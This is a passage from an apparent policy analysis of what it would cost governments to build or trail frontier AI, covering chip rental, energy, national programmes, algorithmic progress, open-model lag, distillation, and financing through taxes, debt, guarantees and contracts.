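The early research would therefore depend on rented chips. The plan's $25 billion would rent about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for a year at the average price OpenAI paid in 2025, as many as OpenAI had at the end of that year. A newcomer renting at short notice would get fewer. A deal like Anthropic's with xAI, which costs $1.25 billion a month, would use up the money in 20 months.

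On-site gas turbines can save a year or more of waiting for a grid connection, but they cost more to run, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Turbines also work better for sites of a few hundred megawatts than for sites of several gigawatts. Spreading the project over places with spare power, such as France, Scandinavia and parts of Australia, would probably help more.

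A government can also move its own project up the queue for a grid connection. The UAE directs its state-owned utilities to put AI first, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues give as one reason it builds so quickly. In Britain, where data centres wait five to seven years for a connection, the same policy would be a form of compulsion, though limited to one industry, and would delay factories, housing and other data centres. A democracy can move fast when it has to. After Russia cut gas supplies to Germany in 2022, Germany built terminals for imported gas within ten months.

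### What governments have committed so far

Existing programmes are much smaller than the $500 billion plan, and their headline figures often mix public money with private investment that may never arrive. In February 2025 the EU announced InvestAI, which was meant to raise €200 billion. In July 2026 the EU opened a tender for up to seven large AI data centres, which it calls "gigafactories". The tender offers at most €10 billion of public money, about half from the EU budget and the rest from member states, and the EU hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion.

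Even if all €30 billion (about $35 billion) arrived, it would pay for less than 1 GW at $40 billion per gigawatt. The public part is less than a tenth of the $125 billion annual bill. Brookings expects the first sites to open around mid-2028 and notes that the public commitment has fallen since the original announcement.

| | Public money | Private or mixed money | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
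| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | At least €20 billion sought | Chips |
| Britain | £2 billion set aside in 2025 for the national AI plan | $30 billion pledged by Microsoft alone, for 2025 to 2028 | Chips and the largest investors |
| Japan (Noetra) | Backing from a state research agency | Investment from 44 companies and organisations | Chips |
| South Korea | Support for competing national models, and about 50,000 Nvidia chips | About 210,000 Nvidia chips for large companies | Processors, though not memory |
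| India | About $1.2 billion over five years from 2024 | Several gigawatt-scale sites announced | Chips and much of the capital |
| Saudi Arabia (HUMAIN) | Part of the next figure | Over $100 billion planned through a state company | Chips, under US conditions |
| UAE | Part of the next figure | About $148 billion since early 2024, at home and abroad | Chips, under US conditions |

Outside the Gulf, none of these governments is trying to match OpenAI. Japan's Noetra is developing models for robots and factories and plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's next-generation chips, roughly 1% of the number in the coalition plan. South Korea has done well for what it spent. Its models are not on par with the best American and Chinese ones, but Epoch AI counted eight of them as notable in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

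The UAE is the exception. Although small, it has enough savings to invest on the scale of the reference bills, and its reported investment of $148 billion is about a quarter of its annual GDP. But some of the money went abroad, and the UAE had to accept limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips. Its planned 5 GW campus, which would be as large as the whole coalition project, will run on those chips.

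Owning the data centre does not remove this dependence. About 70% of the national AI projects in an index by the Center for a New American Security have a foreign partner, usually American. Woodward and Rogoyski report the Center's conclusion that countries which build data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly end up depending on other American technology.

Many of the plans also lack a clear purpose. Leicht found in *Datacenter Delusions* in 2025 that most aimed for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents within two years. That is more than a government needs for its own sensitive work, but even 500,000 is only about 7% of what OpenAI will have at the end of 2026. Governments that will not commit tens of billions of dollars are unlikely to commit hundreds of billions soon, unless something worse than the June order frightens them into it.

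### The sceptics

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most states should not attempt frontier training. The cost compounds every year, and money does not easily buy the other things a programme needs, such as experienced researchers, good training data and the practical knowledge that laboratories gain from years of work. They find that no country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier models.

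They also think the attempt would make a country less safe by taking money from better uses. Most successful cyber-attacks still exploit basic failings, such as software that nobody has updated. For tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, a government could adapt capable open-weight models to its language and needs, train people to test them, and run them on its own machines, where no foreign government could switch them off.

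This case is convincing for small states and for countries starting from almost nothing. It is weaker for a rich coalition, which could cover the cost with half a per cent of its income and recruit many of its own citizens back from American laboratories. Woodward and Rogoyski also acknowledge that the cheaper strategy relies on other countries continuing to release good open-weight models, which the Chinese or American government could restrict. A country that relied on older models might also have to defend itself against attackers with newer ones.

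Brookings proposes something in between, with Europe, Japan and South Korea pooling their money for AI in factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, where they already have strong companies and useful data. This could still cost several hundred billion dollars, but it would not require them to match the best general-purpose models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also want a coalition of democracies, but with the United States as a member. Including the United States would make chips much easier to get but do little to reduce dependence on Washington.

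### The advocates

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the economic case for training a model jointly. It compares training a model to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, so ten countries pay far less to train one model together than to each train their own. Each country can then run its own copy within its borders and under its own laws.

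The article adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of them dislike how private laboratories work and might join a public project. Governments could keep sensitive data within their borders by using federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. European countries have shared large technical projects before, including the particle physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus.

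The best economic argument for a coalition is that sharing saves money. But a frontier laboratory has to keep training new models, so the members would share a large bill every year. The figure for researchers includes people born elsewhere who now work in American laboratories, and the project would have to hire them back at American pay. The existing machines are also small. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, less than 1% of what the coalition would need.

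The success of earlier joint projects depended on how governments organised them. Airbus was a company with its own finances, clear responsibility for its aircraft and customers that placed binding orders. Brookings contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European project to rival the American cloud companies. Gaia-X spent years on standards and never produced a competitor. It had little capital, and no single organisation was responsible for delivering a product. An AI coalition could easily fail in the same way if each member insisted on its share of the sites and contracts.

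*Against Comparative Advantage* uses the history of South Korean steel to question the idea that countries should stick to what they already do well. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against building a large steelworks. The country had no iron ore, few skilled workers and little domestic demand, and the world's most efficient producer was next door in Japan. The American export bank refused a loan. South Korea built the works anyway, and by 1981 the World Bank called its owner, POSCO, the most efficient steel producer in the world. A country can gain an advantage in an industry by investing in it, so a government that looks only at its present strengths may miss industries it could have built.

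The example is a good warning against dismissing newcomers too quickly. But steelmaking changed slowly enough for a new producer to catch up and then earn money from the same plant for decades, whereas AI chips are outdated within about five years. South Korea also had a willing supplier in Japan, whose companies provided much of the technology and whose reparations paid for part of the steelworks. A middle power building frontier AI would need similar help from the United States, whose control it was trying to escape. The essay itself proposes something more modest than a frontier programme, with governments continuing to buy access to the best American models and building their own as a fallback in case they lose it.

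## How much cheaper is it to stay behind the frontier?

A government that wants only a fallback can run a trailing programme, which stays a fixed time behind the best models. This costs less because any level of capability gets cheaper quickly once someone has reached it.

### Why the price falls

The cost of training a model to a given capability keeps falling because developers find methods and training data that need less compute, and chips do more work per dollar. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *a* each year and the work per dollar rises by a factor of *p*, the cost falls by a factor of *a* × *p* each year.

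The best-known early estimate of *a* comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes *a* about 2.8. With *p* at 1.3, the cost falls by a factor of 3.7 a year, so a developer that waits a year saves 73%. The confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which gives savings of 85% to 57%.

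Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the models that reached each level with the least compute so far, which is closer to what a trailing programme does. Its figure of 60 depends on subjective weights. The estimates vary so much because developers rarely publish their training compute and few tests stay useful for long.

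The table shows what it would cost to match an older model, as a share of that model's training cost, if p is 1.3.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 4 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 65% | 52% | 27% | 7% |
| 6-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 50% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 43% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |

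Chips have recently improved faster than that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts p at 1.49 since 2023, which raises the one-year saving in the top row only slightly, from 73% to 76%.

Older capabilities also become cheaper to use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 3.2-fold yearly fall in the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on hard science questions, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. Including that effect, the price falls about fourfold a year.

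Small programmes may save less than the table suggests, because some methods help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains at 2023 compute levels, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer design. The gains were far smaller for tiny models. Epoch AI thinks better data, including text written by other models, may explain much of the rest.

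### The saving on a moving target

The table gives the cost of matching a single old model, but a trailing programme has to match a newer one every year. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, last year's model used a quarter of the compute of this year's. With better methods, matching last year's model now takes only 1/2.8 of the compute it originally used, so a programme one year behind needs about 9% of the leader's current compute.

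If experiments shrink in the same proportion as training runs, a one-year lag would cut the $50 billion bill to about $4.4 billion. A six-month lag would cut it to $15 billion and a four-month lag to $22 billion.

The trailing programme's bill still grows as fast as the leader's. If both triple every year, it reaches any given share of national income about two years after the leader's. A $4.4 billion bill is 0.1% of Britain's GDP and would pass 1% after two years of tripling.

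### What trailing programmes spend

Two Chinese developers publish enough to test these figures. Annualised, Z.ai spent about $366 million on research compute in 2025 (9% of what Anthropic spent) and MiniMax spent about $189 million (5%). The table shows their reported budgets alongside those of two much smaller public efforts.

| | Period | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | Research compute |
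| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | Research compute |
| MiniMax | January–June 2026 | $297 million | All research and development |
| Z.ai | January–June 2026 | About $320 million | All research and development |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Released September 2025 | About $17 million | Computing time, at the rent OpenAI paid in 2025 |
| Brazil or Mexico | Hypothetical | $8 million to $32 million | Chips and electricity for one training run |

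In the first half of 2026, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent about 3% as much on research and development as Anthropic, which spent $9.7 billion according to Kahn's report on its prospectus. The 2026 figures for MiniMax come from Bu's *MiniMax first-half revenue jumps 283%* (2026), and those for Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, come from Ifeng Technology's *Zhipu first-half revenue up 399.7%* (2026). The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI.

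Z.ai's record fits the newer estimates of a. Its GLM-4.7, from December 2025, scored a little below OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, on Epoch AI's capabilities index. That puts Z.ai about eight months behind. For an eight-month lag to cut Z.ai's bill to 9% of Anthropic's, a would have to be about 9. The comparison is rough because the scores have wide margins of error and Anthropic was not the biggest spender.

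Neither company is profitable yet. MiniMax's revenue almost quadrupled to $117 million in the first half of 2026, but its adjusted loss doubled to $293 million. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns that followers' finances could get worse, since their costs rise as the frontier advances while most of the revenue goes to the leaders. A government running such a programme would probably have to cover nearly all of the cost.

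Two universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Switzerland's Apertus model on public machines, using more than 10 million chip-hours, and published everything needed to build on it. Christoph (2026) judges in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* that the same money would have provided more capability if spent on commercial access to stronger models. That access would not have given Switzerland the same independence or a model that others can freely adapt.

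*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz et al., 2025) estimates what Brazil or Mexico would pay to train a model that is behind the frontier but useful to public services. It assumes a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about what DeepSeek-V3 needed. On H100 chips, a run of 90 to 150 days would cost $8 million to $14 million. On older A100s, it would cost $19 million to $32 million, because it would need over six times as many chips.

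These totals are somewhat low even for the hardware alone. Brazil charges a 16% duty on imported chips, yet the study's totals for the two countries are almost identical. With the duty included, the H100 version would cost Brazil $10 million to $16 million. The study also optimistically assumes that the chips reach 55% of their top speed. It leaves out the cost of staff, data and experiments.

### Why DeepSeek and Kimi look so cheap

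Reports that Chinese laboratories train excellent models for a few million dollars are probably accurate about the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run needed about 4 million chip-hours. At the $1.74 per chip-hour that OpenAI paid in 2025, the run would cost about $7 million. The same calculation gives $5 million for DeepSeek-V3.2.

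But final runs accounted for only 12% of research compute at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. If Moonshot's share is similar, its $7 million run implies $30 million to $58 million of total research compute. That excludes salaries, and Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025.

Leicht adds that the quoted figures leave out coding agents and predate a sharp rise in the cost of later training. Nobody outside Moonshot and DeepSeek seems to know their full budgets. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* reports only that Chinese laboratories have raised orders of magnitude less money than their American rivals. When its author suggested that an OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100s to work with, Moonshot's researchers were shocked.

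### How far behind open models are

The best open-weight models are the easiest trailing models to compare with the frontier. Estimates of their lag in 2026 range from three to eight months. The main estimates come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (whose contributors include Barry), Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

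| What the estimate measures | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General capability, best American open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 6 months |
| Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Length of task a model can finish (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
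| General capability, average of the best open models (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine tests in five fields, DeepSeek V4 (CAISI) | 2026 | 8 months |

The lower estimates of the lag may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, sometimes unintentionally when the questions end up in the training data. CAISI's eight-month estimate includes two tests whose questions had not leaked.

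The lag also depends on the task. People preferred Kimi K3's web page code to that of every other model tested, but it did far worse on expert mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in the UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment of its cyber skills, K3 gained full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the leading closed models did so in about 20.

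A lag measured in months also does not show how fast the frontier is moving. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought K3 was probably six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier open models had, but added that "the months are denser now". Epoch AI's figures support this. Its index rose by an average of 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but the four-month lag of early 2026 equalled 8 points, a rate of 24 a year.

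### How much followers owe to the leaders

For a laboratory with Z.ai's budget to stay only four months behind the frontier, *a* would have to be about 350, far above any of the estimates. Followers that stay this close on such a budget must be getting something from the leaders that they don't pay for, unless their test scores are misleading.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how AI developers with less compute might keep up with the leaders. Copying ideas takes fewer resources than finding them. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less compute. But the leaders can copy too, especially from open models. Followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai also still spend more on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI doubts that copying alone could make up for having a tenth of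 the leaders' compute.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a stronger one, helps followers more. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it cuts the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, which is surprisingly little text. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

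Distillation has limits, however. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 62% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 72% for R1. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 34%. Models also learn to reason partly through their own trial and error, and a follower has to fund that training on its own.

Observers disagree about how much the best Chinese models rely on distillation. Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled", while Interconnects describes distillation's role as small at most and credits good engineering. Moonshot says new designs and better data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. Interconnects also suggests that followers save money by aiming at a known target instead of trying to invent the next method.

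A government can't count on distillation, because American laboratories could stop selling access to their best models. If distillation cut Z.ai's spending on research compute by a factor of three to five, the company would have spent $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion in 2025 without it. A rich country could still afford that, but its lag would probably grow too, because its researchers could no longer see what they were trying to match.

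### Whether trailing is enough

Woodward and Rogoyski want most states to negotiate guaranteed access to foreign frontier models, with open-weight models as a hedge. Christoph thinks contracts with several suppliers would leave a government free to drop any one of them, at a fraction of the cost of building at home, provided it has tested switching between them.

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht similarly argued for long-term agreements with foreign developers, and suggested that European allies could share a trailing developer such as Mistral as a fallback. Such contracts protect buyers against price rises and, to some extent, against a supplier that diverts scarce compute elsewhere, but they offer little protection against a government order. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, customers who lost Anthropic's models in June 2026 had no contractual remedy.

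After that order, Leicht argued in *The Moonshot* against building a programme that trails the frontier. If the United States withholds its best models, weaker ones will not protect a country whose rivals have the best. If the United States keeps selling its best models, importing them is cheaper than building worse ones.

This leaves out the case that has actually happened, a three-week interruption affecting two models. A model a few months old could have kept most services running, and no government could have built one in that time. But a government can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free. It has reason to pay for its own trailing programme mainly if it expects such releases to stop, does not trust foreign models, or needs a model trained on its own languages and records.

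Leicht also objects that a permanent follower will never have good enough research agents of its own to keep up, because the leaders use their best agents to improve the next generation. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building rival systems.

The lag need not grow for this reason alone. A follower six months behind has agents about as good as the leader's were six months ago. With the compute the leader had then, it could repeat the leader's progress and stay six months behind, though each month of lag would mean a larger difference in ability. The lag would grow if the follower had much less compute than that, as every trailing laboratory does today, or if the leader's unreleased agents were far better than its public ones.

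Open models have kept pace so far, even though METR thinks AI has greatly accelerated research at Anthropic since late 2025. This is limited evidence against the strongest version of Leicht's claim, because followers could use the leaders' public models throughout that time.

A trailing programme also carries a political risk. Leicht fears that ministers would try to justify the national model's cost by making public bodies and companies use it, even where a foreign one was better. They might also mistake the programme for progress towards the frontier and put off securing access to the best models.

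### Which uses can wait

Lagging behind the frontier matters little for tasks that change little from year to year. Malagon and colleagues give education, legal reasoning, administrative work and local languages as examples. Mozilla estimates that open and closed models can both do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Its chief technology officer told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also finds that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do much of the coding work that made Anthropic rich.

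A lag matters much more when an opponent has a better model. Cyber defence is the clearest example. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Any criminal can download that model, so defenders need one at least as good, and those facing a hostile state need a better one. Leicht expects a similar need to keep up in financial trading, where tiny advantages are worth a great deal, and in regulation, where officials may have to answer many legal challenges written by AI.

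Most public work is routine, so a government could run it on models behind the frontier and buy frontier access only for agencies that face capable opponents. Its frontier contracts would be much smaller, but those agencies would have no adequate substitute if the supplier's government cut them off.

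## How could a government keep paying year after year?

A government can pay for a frontier programme with taxes, borrowing, cuts to other spending, or income from selling access to its models. A rich country could raise $50 billion once in almost any of these ways, but raising it every year is harder. Most legislatures would struggle to approve a budget that doubled each year.

### Taxes, borrowing and cuts

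The table shows how much four governments already borrow, as a share of GDP, and what a $50 billion programme would add if it relied entirely on debt.

| | Yearly borrowing | Public debt | Yearly interest | Added by a $50 billion programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | 6.2% | 100% | 3.3% | 0.15% |
| Germany, 2027 budget | about 4.5% | about 65% | about 1% | 1.0% |
| Britain, 2025–26 | about 4% | about 95% | about 3.5% | 1.25% |
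| Japan, 2026 | about 4% | over 200% | about 2% | 1.2% |

The American deficit and debt figures come from *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (Committee for Responsible Federal Budget, 2026), and the interest figure comes from *The budget deficit swells, while the cost of debt rises* (Peck, 2026). German borrowing is the €210 billion of new federal debt in *Haushalt 2027* (Bundestag, 2026). The other figures are approximate, and definitions differ between countries. For example, Japan's debt is the gross total, without subtracting the state's large financial assets.

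The United States could easily add a programme of today's size. The $50 billion bill is 0.9% of the $5.40 trillion that the federal government collected in fiscal 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). But the programme would compete for money with interest payments, which are growing on their own. *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* (Ma, 2026) reports that net interest rose 8% to $1.05 trillion that year, while revenue rose only 3%. The increase in interest was nearly $80 billion, more than the programme's whole bill.

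Britain has much less room to borrow. The government's margin against its fiscal rule has shrunk to £15 billion, about $20 billion, for 2029–30 (Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026)). A $50 billion programme would cost two and a half times that. The official forecast already relies on borrowing falling to around 2% of GDP, and *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (Hall-Strutt, 2026) calls the margin small relative to the risks. Paying through VAT instead would take a rise of roughly four percentage points, since each point raises about £9 billion.

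Japan's difficulty is the size of its existing debt. If the government's borrowing rate rose by one percentage point and stayed there, it would eventually pay another 2% of GDP a year in interest, which is more than the programme would cost. The full increase would take years because the government replaces its old bonds gradually.

Taxes are the most durable source of funding because a government can collect them every year without adding to its debt. From 1956 the United States paid for most of its interstate highways with fuel taxes that went into a dedicated fund, which protected the project from annual budget disputes. A levy on AI investment could work similarly. The five largest American cloud companies invest roughly $560 billion a year in the United States, so a 9% levy would raise about $50 billion. But the levy would also give companies a reason to build abroad, and revenue would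 fall if the investment boom ended.

Few taxes produce revenue that grows as fast as the bill would if the recent trend continued. After doubling every year for three years, the $50 billion bill would be $400 billion, or 7% of current federal receipts. A legislature might accept one tax rise for a programme it considered vital, but this growth would require a new one every year.

Cuts to other spending run into the same problem, and each one creates an opponent. Christoph suggests that finance ministries ask what the money would achieve in its next-best use, and fund AI through small, staged bets with a limit on losses and a renewal date. That is sensible for a programme behind the frontier, but it would be expensive for one at the frontier because suppliers charge more for compute on short commitments.

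### Why debt suits roads better than chips

AI chips lose most of their value in about five years, so a government that buys them with a longer loan leaves taxpayers paying for machines that the programme has already replaced. A loan for a road can run for decades because the taxpayers who repay it still have the use of the road, and its traffic may add to tax revenue.

Suppose a government buys $50 billion of chips every year and borrows the full price at 4.8%, which the ten-year US Treasury yield recently reached. It repays each loan in equal yearly instalments, and the chips lose a fifth of their purchase price each year.

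| | Pay from taxes | Five-year loans | Ten-year loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in year 1 | $50 billion | $12.4 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Payment in year 5 | $50 billion | $57.2 billion | $34.6 billion |
| Payment in year 10 | $50 billion | $57.2 billion | $63.2 billion |
| Debt just after the tenth purchase | none | $150 billion | $275 billion |
| Value of the chips at that point | $150 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion |

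Ten-year loans look attractive at first because the government gets $50 billion of chips in the first year for a payment of $7.4 billion, and it pays less than the cash price until year eight. By year ten it pays $63.2 billion a year, and $28.6 billion of that goes on chips it no longer uses. A minister who expects to be in office for four or five years would see mostly the savings.

Many governments would replace the old bonds with new ones, as they normally do, rather than pay down the debt. The debt after ten purchases would then be $500 billion, even if taxes covered all the interest. That is 1.5% of GDP for America, which could probably bear it, but 12.5% for Britain.

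The mismatch is smaller while purchases are growing fast. If purchases doubled every year, most of the debt would be on new chips, and the debt on ten-year loans would exceed the value of the chips by only about 12%, compared with 83% when purchases are flat. The gap would widen once growth stopped, which is also when investors might start to doubt the programme.

British accounting rules would expose the problem sooner. The government's main target requires revenue to cover day-to-day costs, including depreciation, the yearly loss in value of what the state owns. A $50 billion road would add perhaps $1 billion or $2 billion a year to those costs, while $50 billion of chips, written off over five years, would add $10 billion a year. If the government bought that many chips every year, the depreciation would reach $50 billion a year by the fifth year.

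Private lenders already treat chips and buildings differently. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors are funding part of Anthropic's build-out. The company leases the chips for five years, while at the data centre the paper describes in most detail, the building's tenant has a ten-year lease with options to extend. A government could sensibly make the same distinction, borrowing for buildings, grid connections and power plants and paying for the chips out of taxes. But the building accounts for only $8 billion of the $40 billion cost per gigawatt.

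The best argument for borrowing more is that the research might produce methods, trained staff and economic growth that outlast the chips. Governments borrow for wars on similar grounds, since the ammunition is gone within days but they hope the result will last. However, wars end, so debt lets a government spread a temporary cost over many years of taxes. A frontier programme has no quieter years in which to repay what it borrowed.

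Chips may also keep their value for longer than the example assumes. Rents for AI chips rose in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply, and owners of older machines benefited. Slower depreciation would shrink the gap, though a government would be unwise to plan on a ten-year shortage.

### Getting customers to pay

Private laboratories have revenue, which most public research lacks. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly twice its compute bill of $8.9 billion. Mowshowitz adds that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in that half and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Those reserves would cover the highest reference bill for a year, but few legislatures would let a public agency keep so much unspent money.

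A state laboratory could sell its models too, but to fund its research that way it would need nearly as much revenue as Anthropic, one of the two leading companies. At Anthropic's gross margin of 85%, it would need about $59 billion of yearly revenue to leave $50 billion for research, before paying any sales staff. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter, and the state laboratory would probably have a worse model to sell at first.

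Leicht expects the first customers of his proposed coalition laboratory to be member governments and companies that need high security. Sales to ministries would give it steady work, but taxpayers would still be paying for it through a different budget. He also thinks the coalition might have to favour the laboratory's models in its home market, even where American alternatives are available. He accepts that this would be a disaster if companies had to use an inferior model. Favouring the laboratory's models would also bring back the compulsion of a war economy, because the state would be deciding what businesses may buy.

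Selling abroad would bring in more revenue but conflict more with the programme's purpose. Foreign customers would want assurances that the government would not suddenly cut them off, as the United States did in June 2026. Giving those assurances would reduce the government's control over the model. Every customer could also probe the model for weaknesses or use its answers to train a rival.

The laboratory could sell an older model and keep its best one for the state. This would protect the newest work, but buyers could choose a free open-weight model instead, so the price would have to be low. Providing customers with compute, support and reliable products would also draw staff and machines away from research. A state programme could probably recover part of its costs this way, but to recover all of them it would have to operate much like the companies it was meant to replace.

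### Ownership, guarantees and contracts

Leicht's model for public ownership is Airbus, which European governments supported for decades before it became highly profitable. Governments would provide most of the early money and own the laboratory, then sell part of it if it succeeded.

This would give the public a share of any success. American taxpayers gained little directly from the rise in OpenAI's and Anthropic's value, while a state that owned a successful laboratory could make a great deal. Governments lent Airbus money to develop each aircraft, and it repaid many of these loans from sales over the following decades. The A320 entered service in 1988, and updated versions still sell. But an AI model may lead for only a few months, so its sales have to repay its cost much faster.

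The United States fought Airbus's subsidies at the World Trade Organization for 15 years and in 2019 put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods. A state laboratory that sold abroad could expect similar complaints.

A government that owns a valuable asset can also be tempted to sell it. In 2024 a Japanese state-backed fund paid $6 billion for JSR, which makes light-sensitive coatings for chip factories. Christoph notes that by May 2026 the fund was reportedly considering a sale, after AI spending had pushed up the value of companies in the chip supply chain. The likely buyers were Japanese, so control would mostly have stayed in the country. A government short of money might be less careful about who bought its AI laboratory.

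**Loan guarantees** require almost no money upfront. The government promises to repay lenders if a laboratory can't, which lets the laboratory borrow more cheaply. Chip suppliers already do this. Investors committed $34.5 billion for the chips that Anthropic is leasing, and Broadcom, which helps make them, guaranteed $30 billion of that. According to Epoch AI, the largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest and the unguaranteed portion pays 8.5%. The guaranteed lenders also get repaid first, so the guarantee explains only part of the difference.

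A government guarantee that cut the interest rate by the full 2.75 percentage points on a $50 billion loan, repaid evenly over five years, would save the laboratory about $4.1 billion in interest, but the government could lose most of the $50 billion if the laboratory failed. Although selling the chips would recover some of the money, a laboratory is most likely to fail when the whole industry is in trouble and second-hand chips are cheap. The government could limit its exposure by releasing the money in stages. Anthropic's lenders are releasing theirs in about 16 parts as the machines arrive.

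Loan guarantees also require a company with enough customers to repay the loan. They could help a private American laboratory or a European cloud company to expand, but if a state laboratory had no customers, the government would have to repay the loan with public money.

**Long purchase contracts** are probably more useful to a government that wants research rather than a financial stake. The government promises to buy a certain amount of compute or research each year, and the supplier borrows against that promise. The government avoids paying $40 billion per gigawatt up front, and the contract can give it a right to particular machines. It still has to pay even if the technology disappoints or a later government loses interest.

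American agencies can generally sign contracts of this kind for up to five years, but Congress still has to provide the money each year. Five years is close to the useful life of the chips. A ten-year contract would have the same problem as ten-year debt unless it required the supplier to replace old machines.

A government could avoid the annual vote by paying for the programme with income from a sovereign wealth fund. But the fund would need $1.25 trillion to produce $50 billion a year at a 4% return. Norway's fund is one of the few that large, and Norway plans to use the income for other purposes.

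### Recent peacetime commitments

NATO members have promised increases in defence spending larger than the middle reference bill. At their 2025 summit in The Hague, they set a target of 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and 1.5% for related spending such as cyber security, infrastructure and innovation. Raising core defence spending from the old target of 2% of GDP to 3.5% would cost Germany about $75 billion a year and Britain about $60 billion at today's GDP.

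Those promises are some evidence that European governments can raise this much when they feel threatened. They are weaker evidence that the governments will keep paying, because most of the increase has yet to happen. NATO set the 2% target in 2014, and about a third of its members were still below it ten years later. Some AI spending might count towards the 1.5%, but that money is also meant for ports, railways and power grids.

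Germany has done more than promise money. In 2022 it created a €100 billion special fund for its armed forces, and in 2025 it added the €500 billion infrastructure fund and exempted most defence spending from its constitutional limit on debt. On 27 November 2026 the Bundestag passed a budget with about €210 billion of new borrowing (Euronews, *Bundeshaushalt 2027*, 2026). That is roughly $245 billion, almost twice the highest reference bill. Planned spending in the core budget is €555.94 billion (Hausding, *Ausgaben von 555,94 Milliarden Euro für 2027 geplant*, 2026).

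The German government could therefore find $50 billion or even $125 billion for a few years. It has the lowest debt of the four countries in the first table, and it has shown that it can change its fiscal rules. But changing the constitution took a two-thirds majority, and the government has already promised the money to other causes. An AI fund would need a new agreement or a share of the defence exemption.

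### Strain in AI finance

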